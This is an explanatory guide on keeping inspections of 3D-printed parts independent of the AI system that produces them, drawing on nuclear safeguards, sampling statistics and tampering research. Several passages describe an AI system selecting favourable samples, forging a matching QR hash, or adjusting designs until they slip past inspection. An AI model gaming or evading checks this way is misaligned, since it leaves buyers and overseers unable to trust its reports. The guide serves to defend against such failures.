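There seems to be no published attempt yet by outsiders to physically remake the product of an AI-directed campaign from 2025 or 2026. In the closest test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues melted ingredients in an electric arc to try to make 34 predicted compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable.

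Only six formed a structure that at least one database predicted to be stable, and two formed a different ordered structure. Ten were disordered versions of the prediction, one was another kind of disordered solid, and eleven were mixtures. The last four did not form as predicted, but the researchers could not identify what formed instead. To tell whether a sample was ordered, the team fitted both ordered and disordered models to its diffraction pattern and looked for the peaks that only an ordered crystal would produce. In Hf₂MoIr, the peak expected at 23.6° was missing, much like the one missing from the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄.

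Three of the 34 met the team's strict standard for success, which requires the predicted ordered structure and no earlier report. Several targets had looked new until the team searched the literature more thoroughly. One, YSnCu, was already in a database of experimental structures, although the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. Di Gianluca and colleagues also note that a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆, proposed by a generative AI model, had first been made in 1971. Someone has to search the literature for each claimed discovery, because no instrument can measure novelty.

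The 31 other results do not prove that those compounds cannot be made. The team used only one method, and a slower one might give the atoms time to settle into an ordered arrangement. The experiment also tested the databases' predictions, not whether another laboratory had correctly identified a powder it had already made.

A real replication could start with the Toronto result, which would take little material to repeat because each reaction used only 0.2 mL of liquid. A chemist elsewhere could make four fresh wells with the winning amount of permanganate, four with the next-best oxidant and a few controls, then give them to a colleague under code numbers. Permanganate's lead was about twelvefold, so even a fairly rough repeat should show whether it was real.

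## Keep the check independent of what it checks

An independent check is a measurement whose sensor, data path, reference and decision rule the checked system cannot alter. Anything that both the system and the check rely on is a shared dependency, and one failure there can make both fail. In a repeat of the Toronto reaction, the list of codes would be a shared dependency, and code numbers would do little to protect the repeat if the AI system that ran the first campaign could alter that list.

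### Finding what the two have in common

The easiest way to find shared dependencies is to trace the verdict back to the object. Suppose a report lists a bracket as accepted because a program compared its weight, 49.5 g, with a minimum of 49.0 g. The program received the weight over a network from a scale. Someone set the minimum, someone chose that bracket, and someone put it on the scale. At each step, the buyer should ask whether the production system could change the outcome, and whether one ordinary fault could affect both production and inspection.

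| Dependency | How one failure can defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A loose thermistor reads low, so the controller and the temperature check both accept an overheated nozzle | A second sensor, calibrated separately |
| Power | The production software can switch off the outlet that feeds the monitor | A separate supply, with any gap in the recording counted as a failure |
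| Network | An intruder on the printer's host computer can reach the stored weights | No connection, or readings written down by hand |
| Clock | The monitor selects pictures using times that the robot reports | The monitor's own clock |
| Golden reference | A printer with altered firmware made the reference part | Destructive tests of the reference part, and a copy of the recording kept elsewhere |
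| Analysis software | Production and inspection use the same faulty program | Separately written software, with the raw data kept |
| Threshold | The production system loosens the limit after seeing the weights | A written limit, fixed before anyone measures |
| Choice of samples | The production system picks brackets that it expects to pass | A random choice by someone else, after printing |
| Custody | Someone swaps a bracket between selection and weighing | Marked parts in sealed bags, or one trusted person throughout |

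People often forget connections between the check and the production system, so their answers about them are worth testing. The buyer can disconnect the production system and run the check again. A standalone scale would still work, but AEGIS, the camera system for pipetting robots, would not, because it needs the robot's timing data to select its pictures. The buyer can also enter a false expected weight in the production records for a bracket already known to be good. If the verdict changes, the check is taking its expected weight from the system it is supposed to check.

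Some sharing is harmless or unavoidable. Two scales in the same room share the same air, and their calibration weights may come from the same supplier. The buyer should write down whatever remains shared, because it affects how far two passing results count as separate evidence.

### One AI system in every role

Suppose the AI system that runs the eight printers also selects 20 of the 200 brackets, directs a robot arm to put them on a networked scale, compares the weights with the limit and writes the report. The scale is then almost the only thing in the table that the AI system does not control, even though the process looks like a proper inspection with 20 physical measurements.

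This can go wrong even if the system isn't dishonest. It might select brackets from the jobs with the fewest warnings, which would leave out the printers most likely to have a problem. Its program might also treat any weight below 47 g as a failed weighing and move on to another bracket. Bracket 137, at 45.6 g, would then be missing from the results, and the system could truthfully report that all 20 recorded weights were within limits. Möller and colleagues' agent made a similar mistake when it recorded missing measurements as the worst possible result.

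Asking a second AI agent to review the report would not help much, because it would be working from the same 20 weights. Another copy of the same model might also consider the 47 g rule reasonable for the same reasons.

A better arrangement is for the buyer to ask the AI system to weigh all 200 brackets and hand over a signed file of the results. Someone working for the buyer waits for the file, then draws 20 numbers at random, takes those brackets from the box and weighs them on a battery-powered scale with no data connection. This takes 20 minutes at a minute per bracket. If the two sets of weights agree, the buyer has some reason to believe the other 180 weights as well. A disagreement shows that the AI system's measurements are unreliable, whatever the cause.

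The check would still depend on the AI system in one way, because the expected weight of 49.6 g comes from the system's own design. A bracket with a badly designed corner could still weigh exactly 49.6 g. To check the design, the buyer has to start from the load the bracket must carry.

### A code printed beside the part

A monitor that watches the printing needs a description of what a good print should look like. Sending that description over the network creates the kind of connection the buyer is trying to avoid. *A Physical Hash for Preventing and Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Brandman, 2017) proposes that the printer make a QR code beside the part, which a camera on the disconnected monitor can read.

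The code contains a hash of the expected process values. Ordinary hashing would not work here, because a laser power of 10.1 watts gives a completely different hash from 10.0 watts, and real measurements always vary a little. Brandman therefore hashes ranges. The designer and the monitor have the same list of ranges, one of which might be 9.5 to 10.5 watts. The method then works as follows:

1. The designer's program finds the range that contains each expected value, joins the ranges into one line of text and hashes it.
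2. The program turns the hash into a printable QR code and adds it to the job.
3. During printing, the monitor measures the same quantities, finds their ranges and hashes them in the same way.
4. The monitor's camera reads the printed code. If the two hashes differ, at least one measurement was outside its expected range.

A measured power of 10.1 watts would match, while 10.6 watts would fall in the next range and change the hash.

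Brandman tested the method by printing a pyramid only 2 mm tall on a CubePro Trio, a plastic printer. A thermistor on the outside of the nozzle measured temperature, and a camera taking 30 frames a second showed how long each of the ten layers took. The expected layer times came from three normal prints.

| Part | What the monitor measured | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal print | 266.5°C, with the expected layer times | Matched |
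| Altered heater calibration | 248.4°C, outside the 260–270°C range | Did not match |
| Internal void with 1 mm edges | Layers 2–5 each took 3–4 seconds longer | Did not match |
| Two outer walls instead of four | All ten layer times changed | Did not match |

The four parts looked the same to the naked eye. Temperature was worth including because, in a separate test on another printer, bars printed at 235°C withstood 22% less stress on average than bars printed at 270°C.

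These results show that the method can work, but one normal part and three altered ones on a single printer are far too few to estimate how often it would be wrong. The layer times also had to be counted by hand, and timing was not accurate enough on a powder-based printer.

The ranges could also cause the monitor to reject good parts. Layer times in normal prints varied by up to one frame, yet each range covered only two frame counts. For layer 2, the monitor would accept 1,411 or 1,412 frames but reject 1,413. If each of the ten layers had even a 10% chance of falling outside its range, about 65% of good parts would fail (1 − 0.9^10). Wider ranges would help, but a hash can't show how large an error was, so a one-frame difference looks the same as a four-second one.

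Bracket 137 would probably pass because its layer times and nozzle temperature were normal. To catch it, the monitor would also need the small wheel that measures filament movement.

### Protecting the expected values

The most serious weakness is that someone who alters the part could also alter the QR code to match. Brandman considered this unlikely because the attacker would have to work out the new measurements, hash them, generate a printable QR code and put it in the job without anyone noticing. That is a lot of work for an intruder, but it may be a short programming task for an AI system that already slices the design and writes the G-code.

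Sturm (2020) describes three cases of tampering in *Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems*. If someone changes only the part, the monitor rejects it. If someone changes only the monitor's expected values, it rejects good parts, which is wasteful but raises an alarm. The dangerous case is a matching change to both, because the monitor then accepts a bad part.

Sturm recommends encrypting the expected values separately from the print file, or including a secret key when hashing them. The key is mainly meant to protect valuable process settings, since without it a thief could try different combinations of ranges until one produced the right hash. Sturm expects this to be slow because the thief would have to print parts with different settings, but anyone who knew the list of ranges could calculate the hashes without printing anything. With 12 possible temperature ranges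 and 10 possibilities for each of ten layer times, there are 120 billion combinations. A modern graphics card could probably try them all in seconds with the hash function Brandman used.

A secret key would make guessing impractical and stop the AI system from forging a matching code. This works only if the designer creates the code on a separate computer and the key never reaches the printer or the AI system.

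### The IDEAS framework

Sturm's dissertation puts the physical hash within a wider design procedure called IDEAS, which has five steps:

1. **Identify** the ways someone could damage the part.
2. **Define** the physical signals that would reveal the damage.
3. **Establish** what those signals look like for good parts.
4. **Aggregate** the recordings into a manageable amount of data.
5. **Secure** the transfer of the expected values to the monitor.

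For the first step, Sturm suggests starting with the properties the part needs, then asking which machine settings affect them and how much change is acceptable. A bracket's essential property is the load it can carry, which depends on its shape and material. With this approach, the buyer would have asked about the amount of plastic, and so measured filament movement, before choosing convenient signals such as sound or layer time.

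The fourth step can undo some of this work. Sturm warns that keeping only a fraction of the readings may hide short defects, and that someone who knows which readings the monitor keeps could place defects between them.

For the last step, Sturm compares three ways to send expected values to the monitor. A network connection is convenient but could let malicious software through. A person could type in the values, which causes mistakes, or bring them on a USB stick, which can also carry malicious software. Sending the values through the printer's own physical signals is slower but avoids both problems.

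A printed QR code uses plastic and time, so Sturm also developed codes that leave nothing behind. In a metal printer, the mirrors can trace a "ghost" QR code while the laser is off. In a plastic printer, small changes in the head's speed can produce a series of tones that a microphone can pick up. In Sturm's tests, this did not make the print take longer or affect the quality of the part. Whichever method is used, the monitor should accept only a short message in a fixed format, because an attacker could exploit a badly written decoder.

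Sturm demonstrated several of these techniques separately. But IDEAS is a guide to designing a monitor, so a manufacturer who follows every step still has to test how often the finished monitor misses bad parts.

### What a signed reading proves

A valid signature on a sensor reading, like one on a log, shows that the reading came from a device with the right key and that nobody has changed it since. A random number from the buyer can rule out an old reading, as in device attestation.

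The signature doesn't prove what was on the scale. Someone could produce 200 signed readings near 49.6 g by weighing one good bracket 200 times. The buyer might notice that the readings were too similar, because good brackets vary by about 0.3 g while repeated weighings of one bracket might differ by only 0.01 g. Weighing 20 good brackets in rotation would make the repetition much harder to notice. A signed photograph can also show a picture of a bracket instead of a real one.

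The device signs data that it has already made from an electrical signal, and many different objects can produce the same signal. Better cryptography therefore cannot link the reading to the bracket, and the buyer needs some other way to do so.

A printed serial number helps identify a bracket, but someone could copy it. Sturm describes physical unclonable functions, which identify an object by random features that are very hard to reproduce, such as its microstructure or small irregularities left by printing. The buyer could photograph the surface of each selected bracket, then photograph it again on the scale. Matching photographs would help to show that it was the same bracket, provided the second was taken of the bracket being weighed, during the weighing. For a batch of 20, it is simpler to have someone from the buyer's side watch the weighing in person.

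The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder backed by the UK government, has a programme called Scaling Trust that aims to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. It is part of Trust Everything, Everywhere, ARIA's wider area of interest in trust between people, machines and AI agents. An agreement between two agents to buy brackets would still depend on someone or something checking the physical brackets. A convincing demonstration would include attempts to swap the object, move the sensor and forge messages.

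### Altered inspection images

Even if the scanner examined the right object, someone could change the image before the inspector saw it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated this in *CT-GAN* (2019). They trained software to add signs of lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans, or remove them, and showed the results to three radiologists.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those from which the software had removed it. After the researchers told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also showed that a small device on its network could intercept scans on their way from the scanner and alter them.

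The experiment did not involve manufactured parts, so these percentages do not apply to brackets. A bracket might be easier to protect because the inspector knows exactly what shape it should have. Its image might also be easier to fake, because hiding a 4 mm void in a solid corner only requires filling a dark patch with values from the surrounding plastic.

Signing each image inside the scanner would reveal later changes, but a signature added after an alteration would make the false image appear authentic. The inspector should also keep the original X-ray views from which the software calculated the three-dimensional image. If someone altered only the final image, recalculating it from those views on another computer would show the void again.

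Blind controls are useful here too. The buyer could include a few brackets with deliberate voids, labelled with ordinary code numbers. If their scans show no voids, either the scanner cannot detect them or something has removed them from the images. For an expensive part, a second scan on an unconnected machine would be worth the cost.

### When the check gives away the design

The owner of a secret design has good reason to object to these sensors, because signals that reveal a bad print can also reveal what the printer is making. In *One Video to Steal Them All*, Chattopadhyay, Ceschin and colleagues (2025) reconstructed G-code from video of desktop printers at work. They assumed a thief had broken into the camera that the operator already used to watch for failed prints. For 16 objects, including gears and keys, the recovered G-code was on average 90.87% similar to the original, and the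 researchers used it to print a working copy of a padlock key.

Industrial machines can leak designs as well. Dolgavin, Gatlin and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Hearsay into Discovery*, connected 11 probes inside a Sintratec S2, which fuses plastic powder with a laser. They needed only the signals from the laser and its two steering mirrors to reconstruct a test bar and a gear. The best reconstruction included about 90% of the original's volume. The trial covered only four prints and required access to the machine's wiring, but a verifier who installs probes to monitor the laser would have the same access.

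Quieter machines do not solve the problem. Yocam, Flack and colleagues (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers*, analysed 144 recordings of two printers that reduce their own motor noise. They tried to identify which of 12 known objects each printer was making, where guessing would be right 8.33% of the time.

| Information available | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
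| 30 seconds of sound | 11.11% |
| 60 seconds of sound | 27.08% |
| Eight 30-second samples spread across the print | 40.28% |
| Length of the recording alone | 63.89% |

Yocam and colleagues did not reconstruct unknown designs, and the total print time would reveal less if many objects took equally long to print. But Brandman's monitor also used timing, measured separately for each layer, to detect a 1 mm void. Hiding the timing from a thief could therefore also prevent the monitor from detecting such a defect.

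*QuietPrint* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, 2026) proposes misleading the listener instead. Its program adds head movements that feed no plastic, so someone who reconstructs the path from sound gets the wrong outline. This increased the printing time of a three-layer key by 55%, from 258 to about 401 seconds. With the same increase, a three-hour bracket would take more than four and a half hours.

They did not test how the extra movements would affect a verifier. If every bracket used the same extra movements, a golden recording of the modified print should still work. If the program chose new movements for each bracket, the old recording would no longer match, and the monitor would need a copy of every new file. Someone who obtained that file could ignore the movements that deposit no plastic and recover the design. Covering the sound with a loudspeaker would be worse, since it could hide the printer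 from the buyer's microphone as well as the thief's.

An enclosure avoids some of this conflict. *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack on Additive Manufacturing* (2026) recommends soundproof material and conductive enclosures to keep sound and magnetic signals from reaching nearby phones. The buyer could put the monitor's sensors inside the enclosure, where they would still receive a clear signal. The enclosure protects the design from people outside but not from the person who runs the monitor. That person could store the raw recordings encrypted and give the designer the key, so that the recordings remain available if someone later disputes a result.

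### Checking an object without learning its design

Arms inspectors have a more extreme version of this problem, because they may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it works. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare an object with a reference warhead while revealing only whether they match. The term "zero-knowledge" comes from cryptography, where it describes a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true.

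In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors behind it. Thick or dense areas block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the interior. To prevent this, the warhead's owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring it to the same final total:

hidden starting count = fixed total − count expected from a genuine object

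Suppose the fixed total is 5,000 and a detector should receive 3,000 neutrons through a genuine object, so the owner loads it with 2,000 beforehand. Another detector, behind a thicker area, should receive 1,000, so the owner loads it with 4,000. If the object is genuine, both end near 5,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the difference in thickness. If missing material lets 3,300 neutrons reach the first detector, it ends at 5,300. A count of 5,000 typically varies by about 71 (its square root), so an excess of 300 is unlikely to be chance.

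An owner with a fake warhead might try to load detectors to suit the fake. The owner must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use with the reference and which with the other object. If the sets differ, the owner has a 50% chance of guessing the inspector's choice. Over five independent rounds, the chance of guessing correctly every time falls to about 3%.

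The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that either side might have altered. Glaser and colleagues tested the method by computer simulation. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues later used real detectors to compare arrangements of metal cubes (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

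In manufacturing, the method might be most useful for batches of identical parts whose internal design is secret. A regulator could compare randomly chosen parts with an approved one without seeing the design. X-rays might replace neutrons for plastic parts, but someone would have to develop suitable detectors that both sides could trust.

Ordinary variation would make this harder than in the calculation. If a good bracket were 0.2 mm wider than the reference or sat slightly out of place, the detectors behind its edges would end above or below 5,000, and the inspector would see part of the outline that the method is meant to hide. Larger detectors would reduce this effect but make small voids harder to find. The inspector could learn even more from a defective part by seeing where it differed from the reference.

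The method also depends on a good reference. In arms control, inspectors might choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, because a country has a strong reason to keep real warheads there. A factory has no equivalent source, so its reference would need the same destructive tests that a golden recording needs. A custom part would have no reference at all.

Most bracket buyers have no need for any of this. They already have the design, and can weigh, scan and break the brackets themselves.

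## Choose how much to test and when to reject

Every test takes time, and some use up brackets, so the buyer has to decide how many brackets to test. That number is simple to calculate once the buyer has decided how many bad brackets would be too many.

### The size of a random sample

Suppose a share p of a very large batch is bad. A randomly chosen item is good with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is therefore:

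1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one bad item. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 items. Dividing 3 by the fraction of bad items gives a good estimate of the sample size needed for a 95% chance, in this case 300.

Real tests miss some of the bad items they examine. If a test detects a share d of them, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With a detection rate of 90%, the buyer must test 332 items instead of 299. At 64%, the AEGIS camera's detection rate on recorded transfers, the number rises to 467.

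In a small batch, each good item the buyer removes makes the next one slightly more likely to be bad. If 10 of the 200 brackets are bad, the first one drawn is good with probability 190/200. If it is good, the second is good with probability 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the first 51 of these fractions gives 0.049, so a sample of 51 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad bracket.

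The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its sampling in the same way. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, give a shortcut for a batch of N items with r bad ones:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

Here β is the risk the inspector will accept of missing them all. For the brackets, this gives 51.8, which rounds up to 52. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the IAEA's approximate formula never overstates the required sample size by more than three items.

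| Bad brackets among the 200 | Brackets to test for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 27 |

These figures assume a perfect test. If the test detects a bad bracket only 90% of the time, a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 bad brackets takes a sample of 57 instead of 51. If only one bracket is bad, the chance of finding it can't reach 95%, because testing all 200 would still miss it 10% of the time.

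If all 51 sampled brackets pass a perfect test, the buyer knows that a batch with 10 or more bad ones would probably have failed. The batch could easily still contain two or three bad brackets.

### Test everything cheaply and a few things closely

If a single bad bracket could injure someone, sampling is almost useless, because the buyer would have to test 190 of the 200. Every bracket then needs a test that leaves it intact. Sensors can monitor every print, and weighing all the brackets at a minute each takes a little over three hours.

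Only a few brackets can practically be broken. Breaking 20 gives a 95% chance of including a bad one only if at least 27 of the 200 are bad. That is enough to catch a weak design, the wrong plastic or a poor slicer setting, because any of these would affect most of the batch.

Nuclear inspectors divide their work in much the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that they rely heavily on counting items, measuring them with tape measures and tipping cans to feel their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to look for subtler changes, such as small amounts missing from many cans.

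Krieger and colleagues work out how to combine cheap and expensive tests when the other side knows about them. In one example, a pool holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel rods and 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount that could make a bomb. An operator could get that much by emptying 4 assemblies or by taking one rod from each of 384. The inspector has three instruments:

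| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest removal it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld viewer | 3 seconds | All the rods |
| Digital camera | 1 minute | 30% of the rods |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | One rod |

The operator's best plan is to stay just below what a less sensitive instrument can detect. For instance, if the operator took 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies, neither the viewer nor the camera would detect it. To have a 90% chance of detecting any such plan, the inspector needs to scan 379 assemblies, photograph 543 and view 172, which takes an experienced inspector about 53 hours. Krieger and colleagues call that unrealistic. Their model assumes that each instrument always detects missing rods above its limit and never below it, and leaves out dummy rods.

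The bracket buyer can use the same reasoning. After weighing all 200 brackets, the buyer should decide how many to scan or break based on how many could have a serious defect that the scale would miss.

### Draw the sample after production

All these formulas assume that every group of 51 brackets is equally likely to be chosen. If the system that makes the brackets can predict or influence the choice, the chance of finding a bad one can fall from 95% to zero, and choosing a larger sample the same way would not help.

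So someone outside the system has to draw the sample, after the printing is finished and the maker has handed over its own measurements. That person should count the brackets first, because a bad one that has gone missing can't be drawn. For 200 items, drawing numbered slips from a bag is good enough.

The IAEA's glossary of inspection terms describes a similar procedure for fuel factories. The operator submits production data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, when it is too late to change the declaration to suit the visit. The agency can also inspect two plants at once, so that nobody can move material between them to have it counted twice. A buyer with brackets in two warehouses could have the same problem if someone moved the good ones between inspections.

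### How nuclear inspectors find many small shortages

Someone could also take a little plastic from every bracket, so that none looks wrong on its own. Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to look for this. As *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* explains, the plant operator supplies all the data, and inspectors compare some of it with their own measurements. If there is no significant difference, they use the operator's figures to check whether any material is missing.

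Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, describe two tests for this comparison. The first looks at items one at a time and raises an alarm if the declared amount exceeds the measured amount by more than three standard deviations. The second averages the differences over the n items in the sample and multiplies by the N items in the batch:

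D = N × [sum of (declared − measured)] / n

D is an estimate of the total shortage. In the simpler of their two error models, its standard deviation is:

σ_D = N × √(σ_R² / n + σ_S²)

Here σ_R is the random variation from one item to the next, and σ_S is the error that all the measurements share, for example from a badly calibrated scale. The test raises an alarm if D exceeds 3σ_D.

For the brackets, the logs imply 49.6 g each. Suppose that good ones vary by 0.3 g, that the shared error is 0.02 g, and that the buyer weighs 51. Then σ_D is about 9.3 g, and the alarm threshold is 28 g. If the whole batch is short by 40 g, less than the weight of one bracket, the chance of an alarm depends on where the plastic is missing:

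| Where the 40 g is missing | Alarm from a single bracket | Alarm from D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 g from each of 10 brackets | 95% | About 70% |
| 0.2 g from each of 200 brackets | About 40% | About 90% |

The second test is better at finding many small shortages, and the first at finding a few large ones. In the first row, D is less reliable because the sample may include only one or two of the light brackets. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* warns that falsified data make D vary more, sometimes with a distribution far from a bell curve, so simple estimates of the detection rate can be wrong. The buyer can run both tests on the same 51 weights without weighing more brackets. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) studied whether using both tests would let inspectors measure fewer items.

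Weighing more brackets reduces the random error but not the error that all the brackets share. Uncertainty about the average filament diameter, for example, might shift every expected weight by 0.1 g. That would raise the threshold to 65 g, and the missing 40 g would probably go unnoticed. Weighing all 200 brackets would lower the threshold only to 61 g, so the buyer would do better to measure the filament.

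The buyer also needs enough data to estimate these errors. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, two measurements in each of two inspection periods were too few. They consider ten measurements in each of three to five periods realistic with reasonable resources. For the buyer, that could mean weighing ten good brackets on each of several days.

Weighing the spools before and after printing provides another check on the logs. According to the logs, the printers should have used 9.92 kg of filament. If the spools lost only 9.88 kg, the printers fed less plastic than that, regardless of where the shortage occurred.

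### When most alarms are false

Tampering may be so rare that even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor detects 95% of bad items and flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 items:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are good, and the monitor flags 999 of them

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (about 9%) are real. Rejecting every flagged item would waste more than ten good items for each bad one. Staff who see that many false alarms may also start to ignore alarms, as happened with the safety sensors in the laboratory that Wattoo and colleagues visited.

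A second test of the flagged items removes most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, it will flag about 90 of the 95 bad items but only 10 of the 999 good ones, so nine in ten confirmed alarms will be real. However, the two stages together catch 90% of bad items instead of 95%, so the first stage should be fairly sensitive.

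For the brackets, the procedure could go as follows:

1. When a bracket triggers an alarm, set it aside and save the raw data. Nobody should reject it or release it yet.
2. Test it with an orthogonal method, mixed with a few unflagged brackets so that the tester doesn't know which is which.
3. If it fails, reject it and hold back any others that might have the same problem, starting with those from the same printer.
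4. If it passes, release it but keep a record of the alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate, 200 good brackets should cause about two alarms. Six or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the buyer should then hold the whole batch, even if every flagged bracket has passed the second test.

Repeating the first test until the bracket passes is a bad idea. If the test passes a bad bracket 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a bad bracket that failed once has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five more attempts.

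The IAEA takes a similar approach when a seal or camera shows something unexpected. Its glossary says that such an anomaly does not necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and that measuring the material settles the question. Inspectors can "freeze" unverified material until they can measure it.

False alarms also matter when judging the whole batch. Burr and colleagues say that the IAEA has historically accepted a sample only if it contains no defects. But the 49.0 g weight limit rejects about 2% of good brackets, so if the buyer tests 51 good ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. The buyer should therefore count only confirmed failures.

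The buyer might tolerate a few ordinary faults. The standards body ISO (2022) publishes two-stage sampling plans for cases like this. The inspector accepts the batch if the first sample has no faulty items and rejects it if the number reaches a set limit. If the number falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides based on the combined total. If a confirmed failure looks deliberate, though, it would be safer to hold the whole batch than to draw a second sample.

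### Two checks with a common weakness

If two checks each miss 10% of bad items and their failures are independent, both miss the same bad item only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared dependency, such as a false reference file, defeats both checks in 5% of cases. The joint miss rate can't be lower than 5%, however good the checks are otherwise. If each check's overall miss rate is still 10%, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases, and the joint miss rate is:

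0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

A third check that relies on the same file would lower this only to about 5.0%. A much cruder check that misses 30% of bad items but shares nothing with the other two would lower it to 1.6%. A buyer who already has two good checks should therefore look for a different kind of check before a more precise one.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says that when it assesses a fault at a power plant, the potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

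Checks can fail together even if they share no equipment, because some defects are hard for any method to find. Suppose half the defects are easy to find and half are hard, and each of two checks misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each check misses 10% overall, but both miss the same defect 1.6% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

The only sure way to find the joint miss rate is to run both checks on the same parts with known defects and count those that pass both. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the buyer would need to test 299 defective parts without a single joint miss, by the same calculation as for sampling. Few buyers will test that many, so most claims of a 1% joint miss rate probably rest on the assumption that the two checks miss defects independently.

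### How inspection methods qualify

The aerospace industry has a standard test for inspectors who look for cracks. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, explains that an inspector may have to show at least a 90% chance of finding a crack of a given size, with 95% confidence. Finding 29 cracks in 29 trials meets this standard, because an inspector with a true detection rate of 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047).

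An inspector who misses one of the first 29 cracks can attempt 17 more, and qualifies by finding all of them, for a total of 45 out of 46. This second chance makes the test slightly easier to pass, and an inspector who finds exactly 90% of cracks in the long run would pass in one round or the other about 7% of the time. The first round is still hard for competent inspectors, since someone who finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row.

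The calculation requires independent trials with the same type and size of defect. Scanning one faulty bracket 29 times would not count, and neither would scanning 29 voids that range from 1 to 10 mm. Testers can instead use many sizes and fit a curve of detection rate against size. According to AFGROW's handbook on cracks in aircraft, NASA has qualified its suppliers with a single crack size, while the US Air Force prefers the whole curve. The handbook also warns that repeating the same trials could give quite a different result, and that the chance of missing a large crack also depends on which cracks are present.

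A crack's orientation, as well as its size, affects whether inspectors detect it. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, generated X-ray images of a weld with 105 simulated cracks and showed them twice to each of five inspectors. Differences between the cracks affected detection more than differences between the inspectors did, although both had an appreciable effect. A very narrow crack that is easy to see can become invisible when turned a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam. Xia and colleagues conclude that knowing which flaws to expect is as important as knowing how well people inspect.

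This is a serious problem if tampering is a concern, because someone who adds a defect on purpose can choose its angle. Suppose an inspection finds 95% of accidental cracks and misses only those at a bad angle. It could well earn a certificate, yet it would find none of the cracks made by someone who always chooses a bad angle.

The same thing could happen without any intent to deceive. If an AI system sees the inspection results and keeps adjusting its designs until they pass, it may end up with parts whose weaknesses the inspection can't detect.

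The buyer should therefore ask someone who knows exactly how the inspection works to design defects that will pass it, and report the results for each kind of defect separately. For the brackets, these could include plastic moved from a critical corner to somewhere harmless, as in the FLAW3D attacks, or layers that touch without bonding. If the inspection finds all 29 voids but none of 29 unbonded layers, an average detection rate of 50% would hide its failure to detect unbonded layers. The buyer should keep the sample size, alarm thresholds and list of planted defects secret from the maker. This trial covers only the defects that its designers thought of, so the buyer should also break a few randomly chosen brackets from every batch, however well the inspection did in its trials.
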